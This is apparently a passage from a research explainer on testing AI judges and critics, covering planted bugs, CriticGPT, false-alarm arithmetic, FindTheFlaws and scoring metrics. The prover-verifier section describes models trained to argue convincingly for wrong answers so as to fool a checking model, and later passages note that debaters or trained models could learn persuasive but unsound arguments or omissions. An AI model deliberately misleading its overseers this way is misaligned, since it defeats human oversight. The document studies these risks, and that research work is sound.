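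Collecting a model's own mistakes is an easier way to get wrong answers. For their school maths questions, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs per problem, ran them and compared the results with the answer key. For the two options, they used one program that gave the right answer and one that didn't.

These mistakes are realistic because the model made them while trying to get the answer right. But the method only works on problems that have an answer key and the model sometimes gets wrong. If the key lists only final answers, solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning will also count as correct.

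The answer key or the tests can also be wrong. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of designs, most of which included a faulty version written by a model. In six pairs, the "faulty" design did the same thing as the sound one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed.

### Small edits to a sound solution

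An experimenter can make a wrong answer by introducing an error into a correct solution, instead of waiting for a model to fail. For logic puzzles, Kenton and colleagues reversed the statements in a correct chain of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. With programs, researchers often change a single operator. They then know exactly where the flaw is, and the correct and flawed versions have nearly the same length and style.

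Some edits change nothing, such as swapping the two numbers that the median function adds together, which leaves the sum the same. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model trained on human mistakes to insert similar bugs. A filter removes edits that change nothing from its training data. Even a real error may not affect the result. In *FindTheFlaws*, four maths solutions that GPT-4 had deliberately corrupted still had the right answer.

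Small edits also tend to be easier to spot than real mistakes. Mahmud had two faulty versions of each of 42 designs, one with a model's own bug and one with a single altered operator. Twelve reviewers judged every version, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed 28 of the real bugs (5.6%) and nine of the artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because an altered operator is a single visible change, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right.

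*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap that is harder to interpret. The best of five code reviewers had an F1 score of 0.847 on artificial bugs and 0.066 on real changes to well-known software. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with five for the artificial bugs. Kumar and colleagues also counted every part of the code that a fix had altered as the location of a bug, although fixes often include tidying up. A reviewer that found the real bug and ignored the tidying would have lost marks. Mahmud's comparison is better evidence because it keeps the design and its sound version the same.

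*BugPilot* (2025) collected accidental bugs by having AI agents add features to existing software and keeping the changes that broke the software's tests. These bugs were more varied than deliberately inserted ones, and harder for agents to deal with.

### Bugs planted by people

People can plant subtler flaws than a rule that swaps operators can. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written, then used the results to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code.

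They illustrate the process with a function that makes n empty lists. ChatGPT's version is correct, and the contractor replaces it with a shorter one:

```
[[] for _ in range(n)]    # ChatGPT's version
[[]] * n                  # with the planted bug
```

The second line also appears to produce n empty lists, but they are all the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Finally, the contractor compared several critiques of the altered code and rated each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether the critique mentioned the planted bug, missed anything serious or invented a problem. CriticGPT learned from these ratings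 through RLHF.

Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable. On unaltered code, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better. Many programs had no serious flaw, and contractors couldn't always check an obscure complaint or tell what a critique had left out. When they knew about a planted bug, they could at least check whether the critique mentioned it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

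McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a rater had already noticed. On planted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more than experienced contractors, although the contractors could run the code and typically took about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time over the contractors'. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time over the contractors' and 62.7% of the time over ChatGPT's.

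CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs, but it may not have been worse at finding them. Someone had already caught all of these bugs, and they were easier than the planted ones, so the contractors' own critiques were better too. But training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's until the researchers added a search for longer critiques. ChatGPT had also had more training, which may explain part of the difference.

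OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and CriticGPT both invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did so less than CriticGPT alone, and their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's. Models that invented more problems also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues call the rate of invented and trivial problems "still quite high", and they report that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that didn't exist.

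Most of these results show which critique people preferred, not whether a critique led them to the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts directly by giving contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard competition problem, without running the code. Comments from an early critic gave no significant benefit. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce correct solutions to these problems, and the researchers suspect that one critique was too little effort to find the mistakes in the incorrect ones.

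CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique did so in 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem.

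### Newer critics and false alarms

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI let GPT-5 read all of a project's code and run programs. With this access, the model found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

They then trained a reviewer to make fewer but more reliable comments, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by the company's coding model. These are rough measures of accuracy, since a programmer may follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

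False alarms are still the more common error for many models. Mahmud gave each of the 12 reviewers 114 faulty designs and 114 sound ones, after removing the six mislabelled pairs. Together they missed 59 bugs and raised 325 false alarms, often because they misapplied a rule of the programming language or invented a requirement.

Asking for more care doesn't always help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code. In Mahmud's experiment, the order of the response mattered more. GPT-4.1 scored 70% when it gave its verdict before explaining it, and 86% when it worked through the code first.

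### Models trained to mislead

The pilot studies at New York University found that an ordinary model often argues badly for an answer it thinks is wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to argue convincingly for wrong answers. They used school maths problems with known answers. A large "prover" model wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" model estimated whether they were correct.

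The training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier's next round of training includes these solutions, so it learns to recognise the tricks it missed, and the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

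Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound apart from one small flaw, such as an equation that misstated the problem. People who checked them under time pressure became less accurate from round to round, though they still did fairly well. This evidence comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be flawed.

The helpful solutions became easier for people to check, which was the research's main aim. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easy to check.

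Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could replace the people who plant flaws for training critics. But training the prover requires an answer key to confirm that each sneaky solution is wrong, so it can't yet produce misleading essays or plans on questions that have no answer key. The flaws are also ones that fooled a particular verifier, and a different judge might spot them easily.

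The two roles can also develop different styles. When the researchers tried another way of rewarding the prover, the verifier didn't improve as steadily. They suspect that sneaky and helpful solutions had come to look different, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

### Checking the wrong answers

An experimenter can hide the task to test whether wrong answers are too easy to spot. If someone who doesn't know what an output was supposed to do can still tell good from bad, a judge could score well without assessing the work, just as models can often pick the right multiple-choice option without seeing the question. McAleese and colleagues ran a related test by training classifiers to recognise code with planted bugs. Small classifiers struggled, so there was no obvious giveaway. Larger ones did better, but that isn't necessarily a flaw in the dataset, because a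 capable model may be finding the bug itself.

The planted flaw also has to break something the task requires, and the output should have no other serious flaw. Otherwise, a judge that rejects the output for a different reason gets credit for catching a flaw it never noticed. Mahmud checked the reasons as well as the verdicts. Overall, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The sound version needs to be checked just as carefully. One design fooled all 12 reviewers because the specification didn't match the supposedly correct code.

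Finally, a debate or a critic that helps with planted flaws should also help with mistakes that models make by themselves. A set of natural mistakes has its own bias, though, because it includes only those that someone noticed. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, and point out that such a test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real.

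### Three flawed medians

The median function from earlier can't serve as the sound version of a pair, because it rearranges the caller's list and gives an unhelpful error when the list is empty. Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, averaging the middle two values if necessary, without changing the list, and to raise a `ValueError` if it is empty. This function does that:

```
def median(values):
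    if not values:
        raise ValueError("the list is empty")
    ordered = sorted(values)
    n = len(ordered)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[n // 2]
    return (ordered[n // 2 - 1] + ordered[n // 2]) / 2
```

Here are three ways to break it:

| Flaw | Change to the code | Result for [3, 1, 2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sort | `sorted(values)` becomes `list(values)` | 1.5 |
| Rounds down | The final `/ 2` becomes `// 2` | 2 |
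| Rearranges the list | `values.sort()` and `ordered = values` replace the sorting line | 2.5, but the caller's list is now [1, 2, 3, 4] |

The missing sort is a serious flaw and the only one, but almost any unsorted example exposes it. A reader who has never seen the task could also guess that something is wrong, because the variable called `ordered` holds a list that hasn't been sorted.

Rounding down is a better test. The function already uses `//` three times, so one more doesn't look odd, and a reader who doesn't know the task can't tell whether whole numbers were wanted. The flaw matters, since a median temperature of 11.5°C becomes 11°C. A judge who tries an example can still miss it, because the function gives the right answer for [1, 3] and for every list with an odd number of values. But the flaw is a one-character edit, the kind that Mahmud's reviewers caught more easily than real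 bugs, so a good score on such edits would need to be confirmed on natural mistakes.

The version that rearranges the list is the most realistic of the three, since a programmer could easily write it by accident. It returns the correct median every time, so it would pass a check against an answer key containing only medians. It counts as flawed because the task prohibits changing the list. Without that rule, a judge who accepted the function could reasonably dispute being marked wrong.

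## Finding the flaws in a long output

A judge who sees the sound median function next to the version that rearranges the caller's list only has to look at the lines that differ. If the flawed version is instead somewhere in a 900-line program, with no sound version to compare it to, the judge has to search without knowing whether the program has flaws, how many, or where. After finding one flaw, the judge still has to look for others. If the judge finds none, the program may be sound or the judge may have missed something.

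Omissions are especially hard to find because the judge has no faulty line or sentence to point to. A median function that doesn't check for an empty list has no wrong line, so the judge has to think of empty lists unprompted. Similarly, an essay about a new tax could be accurate in every sentence and never mention who ends up paying it.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose an output makes n claims, all of them true, and a judge wrongly objects to any given claim with probability f. The judge lets one claim pass with probability 1 − f and, if the judge's errors are independent, lets all n pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false objection is therefore:

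1 − (1 − f)^n

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of true claims (f = 2%), and these errors are independent, the judge would find fault with 18% of ten-claim answers and 87% of 100-claim reports even when every claim is true.

The judge could object less readily but would then miss more real flaws. The table below applies the earlier model of a judge's impressions to single claims, with true and false claims separated by a d′ of 2.

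| True claims the judge objects to (%) | Perfect 100-claim reports that draw an objection (%) | False claims the judge catches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9 | 76 |
| 2 | 87 | 48 |
| 1 | 63 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 |

A judge checking a single claim can catch 76% of false claims at a 10% risk of a false alarm. If the risk must stay at 10% across a whole 100-claim report, the same judge catches only 14%. Catching 76% would then require a d′ of about 3.8. Checking the claims one at a time might raise d′, but the overall risk of a false alarm would still grow with the number of claims.

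In practice, a judge's errors often aren't independent. A judge who misunderstands a convention may object every time the report uses it. The average number of false objections is still nf, or two per report when f = 2%. But the objections fall on fewer reports, so the share of perfect reports that draw an objection would be below 87%.

False alarms also add up when a system runs extra checks on the same claim. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI systems that look for invented references in papers. Some flagged a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from individual databases. If about 2% of references are false, a realistic rate for published papers, the best systems would be right about once in every six to ten flags. The most aggressive systems would be right less than once in every 35 flags, even though they catch at least 87% of the false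 references.

*FinVerBench* (2026) measured both kinds of error in models checking financial statements, some of which contained planted mistakes. The results cover only one prompt and mistakes that could be found from the figures in the statement.

| Checker | Planted errors caught (%) | Sound statements flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arithmetic rules | 51.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 |
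| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen caught nearly twice as many errors as Gemma, but both models' results give a d′ between 0.8 and 0.9. Most of the difference arose because Qwen objected more readily. Claude Sonnet 4 missed no errors and objected to no correct statements, so a good enough judge can avoid the trade-off between the two, at least on statements where a sum is either right or wrong.

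### Critiques as a help to searching

If a model points out a possible flaw, a person can check that flaw instead of searching the whole output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this at OpenAI, two years before the company's CriticGPT experiments on planted bugs. The models are long out of date, but the study is still relevant because participants had to search for flaws rather than choose between answers.

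Participants read summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting, and wrote as many criticisms as they could. They were free to read only as much of the text as they needed. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other they also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

One example is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, but the last line reveals that the king is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game. A reader who stopped before the last line would have had no reason to raise this.

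With the model's critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in things the summary had left out. That makes sense, because a critique can state what is missing, and a person can then check that statement against the text.

But people might also have adopted complaints that were wrong. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the flaw. Other people found that flaw 27% of the time without the model's critiques and still only 45% of the time with them.

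The writers also judged whether each criticism of their summaries was valid. They accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without it, so people were hardly less careful with help. Help raised the number of valid criticisms per summary from 0.62 to 0.96 and, by the same figures, the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to say whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique explaining it. The model was better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. They concluded that models may have knowledge of problems that they can't, or don't, put into words. Some of this apparent knowledge could also come from surface cues, such as clumsy wording, that are common in bad summaries but aren't the flaws themselves.

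Unstated knowledge would be a problem for debate too. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of a model predicting the most likely next word in a document. Its best guess may rest on statistical patterns that it can't describe. If training rewards the model for persuading a judge, it has an incentive to choose a word that is easier to defend instead.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

Most oversight experiments record only whether the judge's verdict was right. *FindTheFlaws*, the source of the misleading science solutions described earlier, also scores whether the judge named the actual error. It has five groups of data:

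| Dataset | What the judge reads | Where the flaws come from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to 222 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | A sound and a flawed solution to each of 191 science questions | GPT-4's drafts, most of which experts made subtler |
| Modified TheoremQA | A sound and a flawed solution to each of 95 questions, mostly technical | Errors that GPT-4 inserted and people checked |
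| Python650 | 648 programs, with arguments for and against each one | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted, and mistakes in its arguments |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Establishing the ground truth took a lot of expert time, and the experts often disagreed. Two clinicians worked on every medical question, could look things up online, and typically spent 29 minutes on each. The researchers started with 319 questions and set aside 97 because neither clinician had given the official answer. Those questions may have been hard, had mistakes in their answer key, or reflected differences between British and American practice.

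In CELS, at least two experts marked every sentence. The researchers counted a sentence about surgery as flawed only if both reviewers objected to it. Both objected to 598 of the 2,383 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. The average surgical argument had 11 sentences, so the two doctors reviewing it disagreed about roughly two of them. The researchers excluded these disputed sentences from the scoring, but a judge who has to pass or fail a whole argument must take them into account.

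The researchers tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, both now old. They scored verdicts by F1 for identifying sound reasoning. The score for naming the error is the share of flawed cases in which the judge described the same problem as the expert. The table gives the highest score by any model.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, experts |
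|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | – | 0.691 | – |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | – | 0.874 | – |
| Python programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Arguments about the programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.596 |
| Flawed arguments with the right verdict | – | – | 0.401 | 0.264 |
| CELS law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| CELS Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
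| CELS surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

The two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, so the drop from 0.970 to 0.768 on arguments about programs doesn't mean that a fifth of the verdicts were reached for the wrong reason. Comparing models is more informative. On the science solutions, *FindTheFlaws* reports that GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but that it was worse at naming the error. Recognizing that a solution is wrong therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from identifying the error.

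Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about how to describe an error. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, and it may have favoured certain wordings. The experts scored 0.596 on arguments about programs, which shows how often two competent people describe the problem differently or see a different problem.

Another likely cause of the clinicians' low scores is that they didn't know how common flaws were and may have trusted fluent answers too much. A single clinician accepted 92% of the sound medical answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones, on questions the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 usually got them wrong. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians how badly the model did on these questions. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time instead of 69%) and with the answer key more often.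 The other clinicians didn't change.

*FindTheFlaws* also includes a rough test of whether models find errors better by comparing two solutions than by searching one. The researchers gave o3 the sound and the flawed solution together, told it which was which, and asked for the first error. On the science questions, its answer matched the experts' in 78.5% of cases, compared with 69.1% for the best model that saw only one solution. On the TheoremQA questions, the figures were 90.5% and 87.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even with the sound solution for comparison, o3 disagreed with the experts on about one science question in five, which suggests that "the first error" is not always well defined.

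### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed output without having found its flaw. Suppose the judge who catches 48% of false claims and wrongly objects to 2% of true ones reads a report with 99 true claims and one false one. The judge will object to the false claim 48% of the time, but will object to at least one claim, and so reject the report, 93% of the time. If we counted only verdicts, the judge would seem to catch nearly every flawed report. Even a judge who objected to 2% of claims at random would reject 87% of such reports.

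Adding perfect reports to the test would expose both judges, because they would reject 87% of those too. But this change wouldn't expose a judge who relies on a cue that happens to go with the flaws. Suppose the flawed programs in a test all have fewer comments than the sound ones. A judge who rejects sparsely commented code would get every verdict right on that test, but would pass a well-commented program with the same bugs. *FindTheFlaws* raises the concern that oversight methods may rely on shortcuts that work on today's test questions but stop working as the problems get harder, and that a score based on verdicts wouldn't reveal this in advance.

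The reason also matters because people act on it. If a judge rejects the function that rearranges the caller's list, but does so for its confusing variable names, the programmer will rename the variables and leave the real flaw in place. The reason matters less in a two-option question. If a judge picks 2.5 for a bad reason, the answer is still 2.5, and nobody needs the reason afterwards.

Careful readers can also miss bad reasoning when the conclusion is right. When GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on the Python programs, programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments. These are the "flawed arguments with the right verdict" in the table, and some of them identified the wrong bug in a broken program. The best model named the problem in 40.1% of cases, and human experts did so in 26.4%. The researchers read some of the failures and found that both people and models often missed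 subtle mistakes when an argument's conclusion was right. They also think some cases may be ambiguous, because the experts agreed with one another so little.

If training rewards a debater whenever the judge reaches the right verdict, it will reward many arguments of this kind. A debater on the right side could then learn to say whatever sounds convincing, and the judge's accuracy would look fine until the debates covered questions where the truth is harder to argue for.

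A judge who explains a correct verdict poorly may still have noticed the flaw and not just been lucky, since Saunders and colleagues found that a model can be better at detecting flaws than at describing them. An experimenter can test this by repairing only the flaw and showing the judge the output again. A judge who had noticed the flaw, even without being able to name it, should be more willing to accept the repaired output, while one who had objected to something else, such as the variable names, would still object.

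### Planted errors in research papers

Economists have recently studied the search problem using whole research papers. Between January and April 2026, a University of Zurich project used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating policies such as taxes and subsidies. Checking them by hand would have cost too much, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew up CRED, a list of the kinds of error such papers can contain, and measured how many planted errors of those kinds AI models could find.

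*Recall* is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and *precision* is the share of its reported errors that are real. On papers with one planted error each, recall was about 30% for the first reasoning models, eighteen months before the study. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

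The 99% recall is much better than the table of d′ values suggests for a long document, but a checker can raise its recall just by reporting more suspected errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, with an expert deciding which reported errors were real. They used an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision result doesn't show how many false alarms the model with 99% recall raises.

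Recall was lower when a paper contained more than one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested papers with two errors on only some models, and have not yet tested all of the newest ones. The drop may be because a model tends to stop looking after it finds one serious error. It matters because bad papers rarely have only one flaw. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely leave unread.

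Precision is harder to measure than recall in any test with planted errors. If a checker reports something that nobody planted, the report may be a false alarm or may identify a real mistake in the original paper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes this problem in a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. All the systems missed the same seven errors. But the test gives no figure for precision, because nobody had checked the original papers in enough detail to say which of the systems' other complaints were justified.

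*To Err Is Human* (2025) deals with this by measuring precision and recall on different papers. For precision, people reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers about AI. For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes, six in each of 15 papers, and counted how many the checker found. Recall on planted mistakes may still differ from recall on natural ones.

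The difficulty is obvious when people use these checkers on real work. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the Zurich project's 1,000 papers. The magazine also had Refine, a research-checking company, examine 100 papers that leading economics journals accepted in 2026. Several AI models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and a human reviewer looked over the results for serious errors. One paper in ten had at least one grave error.

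Neither count means much without a false-alarm rate. A checker that wrongly objected to 2% of claims would flag 87% of flawless 100-claim papers. The Refine figure for grave errors is more believable because a person looked for false alarms, but The Economist warns against comparing the two figures directly. The same report describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda on papers in economic theory, in which AI made suspected flaws easier to check but could not reliably replace people in finding them. That result is hard to reconcile with 99% recall. One possible explanation is that a list such as CRED narrows the search to known kinds of error, while a flaw in a theoretical argument may not belong to any of them.

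Someone also has to read those 42 issues. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a code reviewer should mention a possible bug. If the bug is real with probability p, the net benefit of mentioning it is:

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes a programmer five minutes, a false alarm wastes another five, and catching the bug now saves an hour of work later. The comment is then worth making if it is more than about 15% likely to be right. If the bug would take only ten minutes to fix later, the comment has to be at least 67% likely to be right. Giving the reviewer more time to reason helped mainly by reducing false alarms, because the reviewer already caught a large share of the known serious bugs with little reasoning.

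When a checker supplies the reward for training a model to write code, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. They warn, however, that a model trained too hard on such a checker's reward may become overly cautious. The formula for false alarms suggests one way this could happen with essays and reports. A model that makes 50 true claims instead of 100 lowers its chance of drawing a false objection from 87% to 64%, so training could reward omissions, which are the flaws a judge is least likely to notice.

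## Scoring the judge when outputs are partly right

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match an answer key, so a judge gets the same credit for being 51% sure of the right answer as for being 99% sure. The *logarithmic score* that Michael and colleagues used, log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, also rewards judges for stating their confidence honestly. A judge who is 80% sure of the right answer scores log₂(0.8), or −0.32, and one who is 80% sure of the wrong answer scores log₂(0.2), or −2.32. If a judge favours the right answer on 80% of questions, its score averages −0.72 when it states 80% confidence every time and −1.34 when it states 99%. Its accuracy is 80% in both cases, but −1.34 is worse than the −1 it would score by answering "50-50" throughout.

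Both scores need an answer that is simply right. Suppose that experts instead grade three median functions from 0 to 1, and two judges, Ana and Ben, grade them too:

| Function | Experts | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, but with a vague error message | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rearranges the caller's list | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't sort | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Ana has swapped the grades of the best two functions, and Ben has swapped those of the worst two.

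### Pass marks

An experimenter can turn these grades back into right and wrong verdicts by setting a pass mark, but the choice of mark can change which judge scores better, even when the grades stay the same. With a pass mark of 0.5, the experts pass the first two functions, and Ana agrees with them on all three while Ben agrees on only one. With a pass mark of 0.8, the experts pass only the first function, and Ben agrees with them on all three while Ana agrees on only one.

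The data rarely show where to set the cutoff. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this a policy decision. Researchers can make it less arbitrary by basing it on what experts achieve. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, did this for 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the researchers set the cutoff at ten. An answer that meets fewer gets no credit, and one that meets more gets partial credit.

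GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule. The median physician's answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero under it.

A pass mark also makes the judge's strictness matter more. Zheng and colleagues' main grader, GPT-5.1, judged 36.9% of criteria met in a set of answers where two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% met. At those rates, an answer that physicians credit with 12 criteria would get eight or nine from GPT-5.1 and fall below the pass mark.

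Other judges are too lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested judges on university-level proofs with a pass mark of 0.9. Some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, passed many proofs that people had rejected. Asking for a plain pass or fail instead of a grade didn't fix this. The judges' written comments often described serious flaws in proofs that they then passed.

A pass-or-fail verdict also hides how far an output was from the cutoff between passing and failing. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with that cutoff. If every score moves 50% farther from the cutoff, the judge's opinions have become more extreme, but no verdict changes. Cole recommends at least three grades, such as fully met, partly met and not met. In tests on maths and science answers, three grades revealed all 14 distortions that Cole had designed to be invisible in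 pass-or-fail verdicts. However, the statistical model behind this result did not fit medical answers.

### When most outputs are good

Suppose everyone agrees on the pass mark and 77 of 100 outputs meet it. A judge that accepts every output is 77% accurate. A judge that checks the outputs, but wrongly accepts some and wrongly rejects others, can have the same accuracy.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and flawed outputs, separates them. The formula for each F1 score is:

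F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "good", TP is the number of good outputs the judge accepts, FP is the number of flawed outputs it accepts, and FN is the number of good outputs it rejects. For the verdict "flawed", TP is the number of flawed outputs it rejects, and the FP and FN counts swap.

| | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted, out of 77 | 77 | 60 |
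| Flawed outputs rejected, out of 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Accuracy (%) | 77 | 77 |
| F1 for "good" | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| F1 for "flawed" | 0 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

A judge who flipped a coin would get a macro-F1 of about 0.46 on these outputs, which is a useful baseline for interpreting a reported score of 0.7.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 partly because a protocol can change how lenient a judge is. Consultancy, for example, tends to make judges agree with the proposer, which raises accuracy whenever the proposer is usually right. The separate F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers can also show where a gain comes from. In the three pairings where debate beat consultancy, it raised F1 by 21 to 25 points for incorrect answers but by 4 to 7 points for correct ones.

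Macro-F1 still treats every flawed output as equally flawed. With a pass mark of 0.8, accepting the function that rearranges the list lowers a judge's score as much as accepting the one that doesn't sort. Adding grades doesn't entirely solve this. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, uses three verdicts and calculates an F1 score for each. But F1 ignores the order of the verdicts, so confusing "satisfied" with "partially satisfied" counts the same as confusing it with "not satisfied".

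### Error, order and loss

An experimenter can avoid pass marks by comparing the judge's grades directly with the reference grades. There are several ways to do this, and they give different results for Ana and Ben.

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Pairs ordered correctly | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Quality lost by using the judge's top choice | 0.3 | 0 |

The average error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade. Ana's is lower, because her two mistakes are 0.3 each while Ben's are 0.4 each. The share of pairs ordered correctly is the same for both judges. Researchers often report this as *Kendall's τ*, which, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Both judges get a τ of 1/3.

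The last measure matters to someone who wants one function to use. Ana's favourite is the function that rearranges the list, which is worth 0.6 when a function worth 0.9 was available. Ben's favourite is the best function, so his mistake about the other two doesn't affect the choice. But someone who wanted to throw out the worst function would do better to ask Ana.

The ranking of real graders can also depend on the measure. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7 and compared their grades with those of several models that are now old. When the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered the proofs slightly better than o3 did, with a τ of 0.529 against 0.502, but its average error was larger, at 1.34 points against 0.96. One reason is that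 grading every proof too high by the same amount increases the error without changing the order, and Gemini gave 0.63 points too much on average, while o3 was almost unbiased.

Ma and colleagues then measured how many points were lost by relying on a grader to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The best proofs averaged 4.62 points, and the final grader's picks averaged 4.14. Picks by a grader that could only mark proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because it couldn't distinguish an adequate proof from an excellent one. The final grader used a finer scale but also combined five runs, so the scale may not account for the whole difference.

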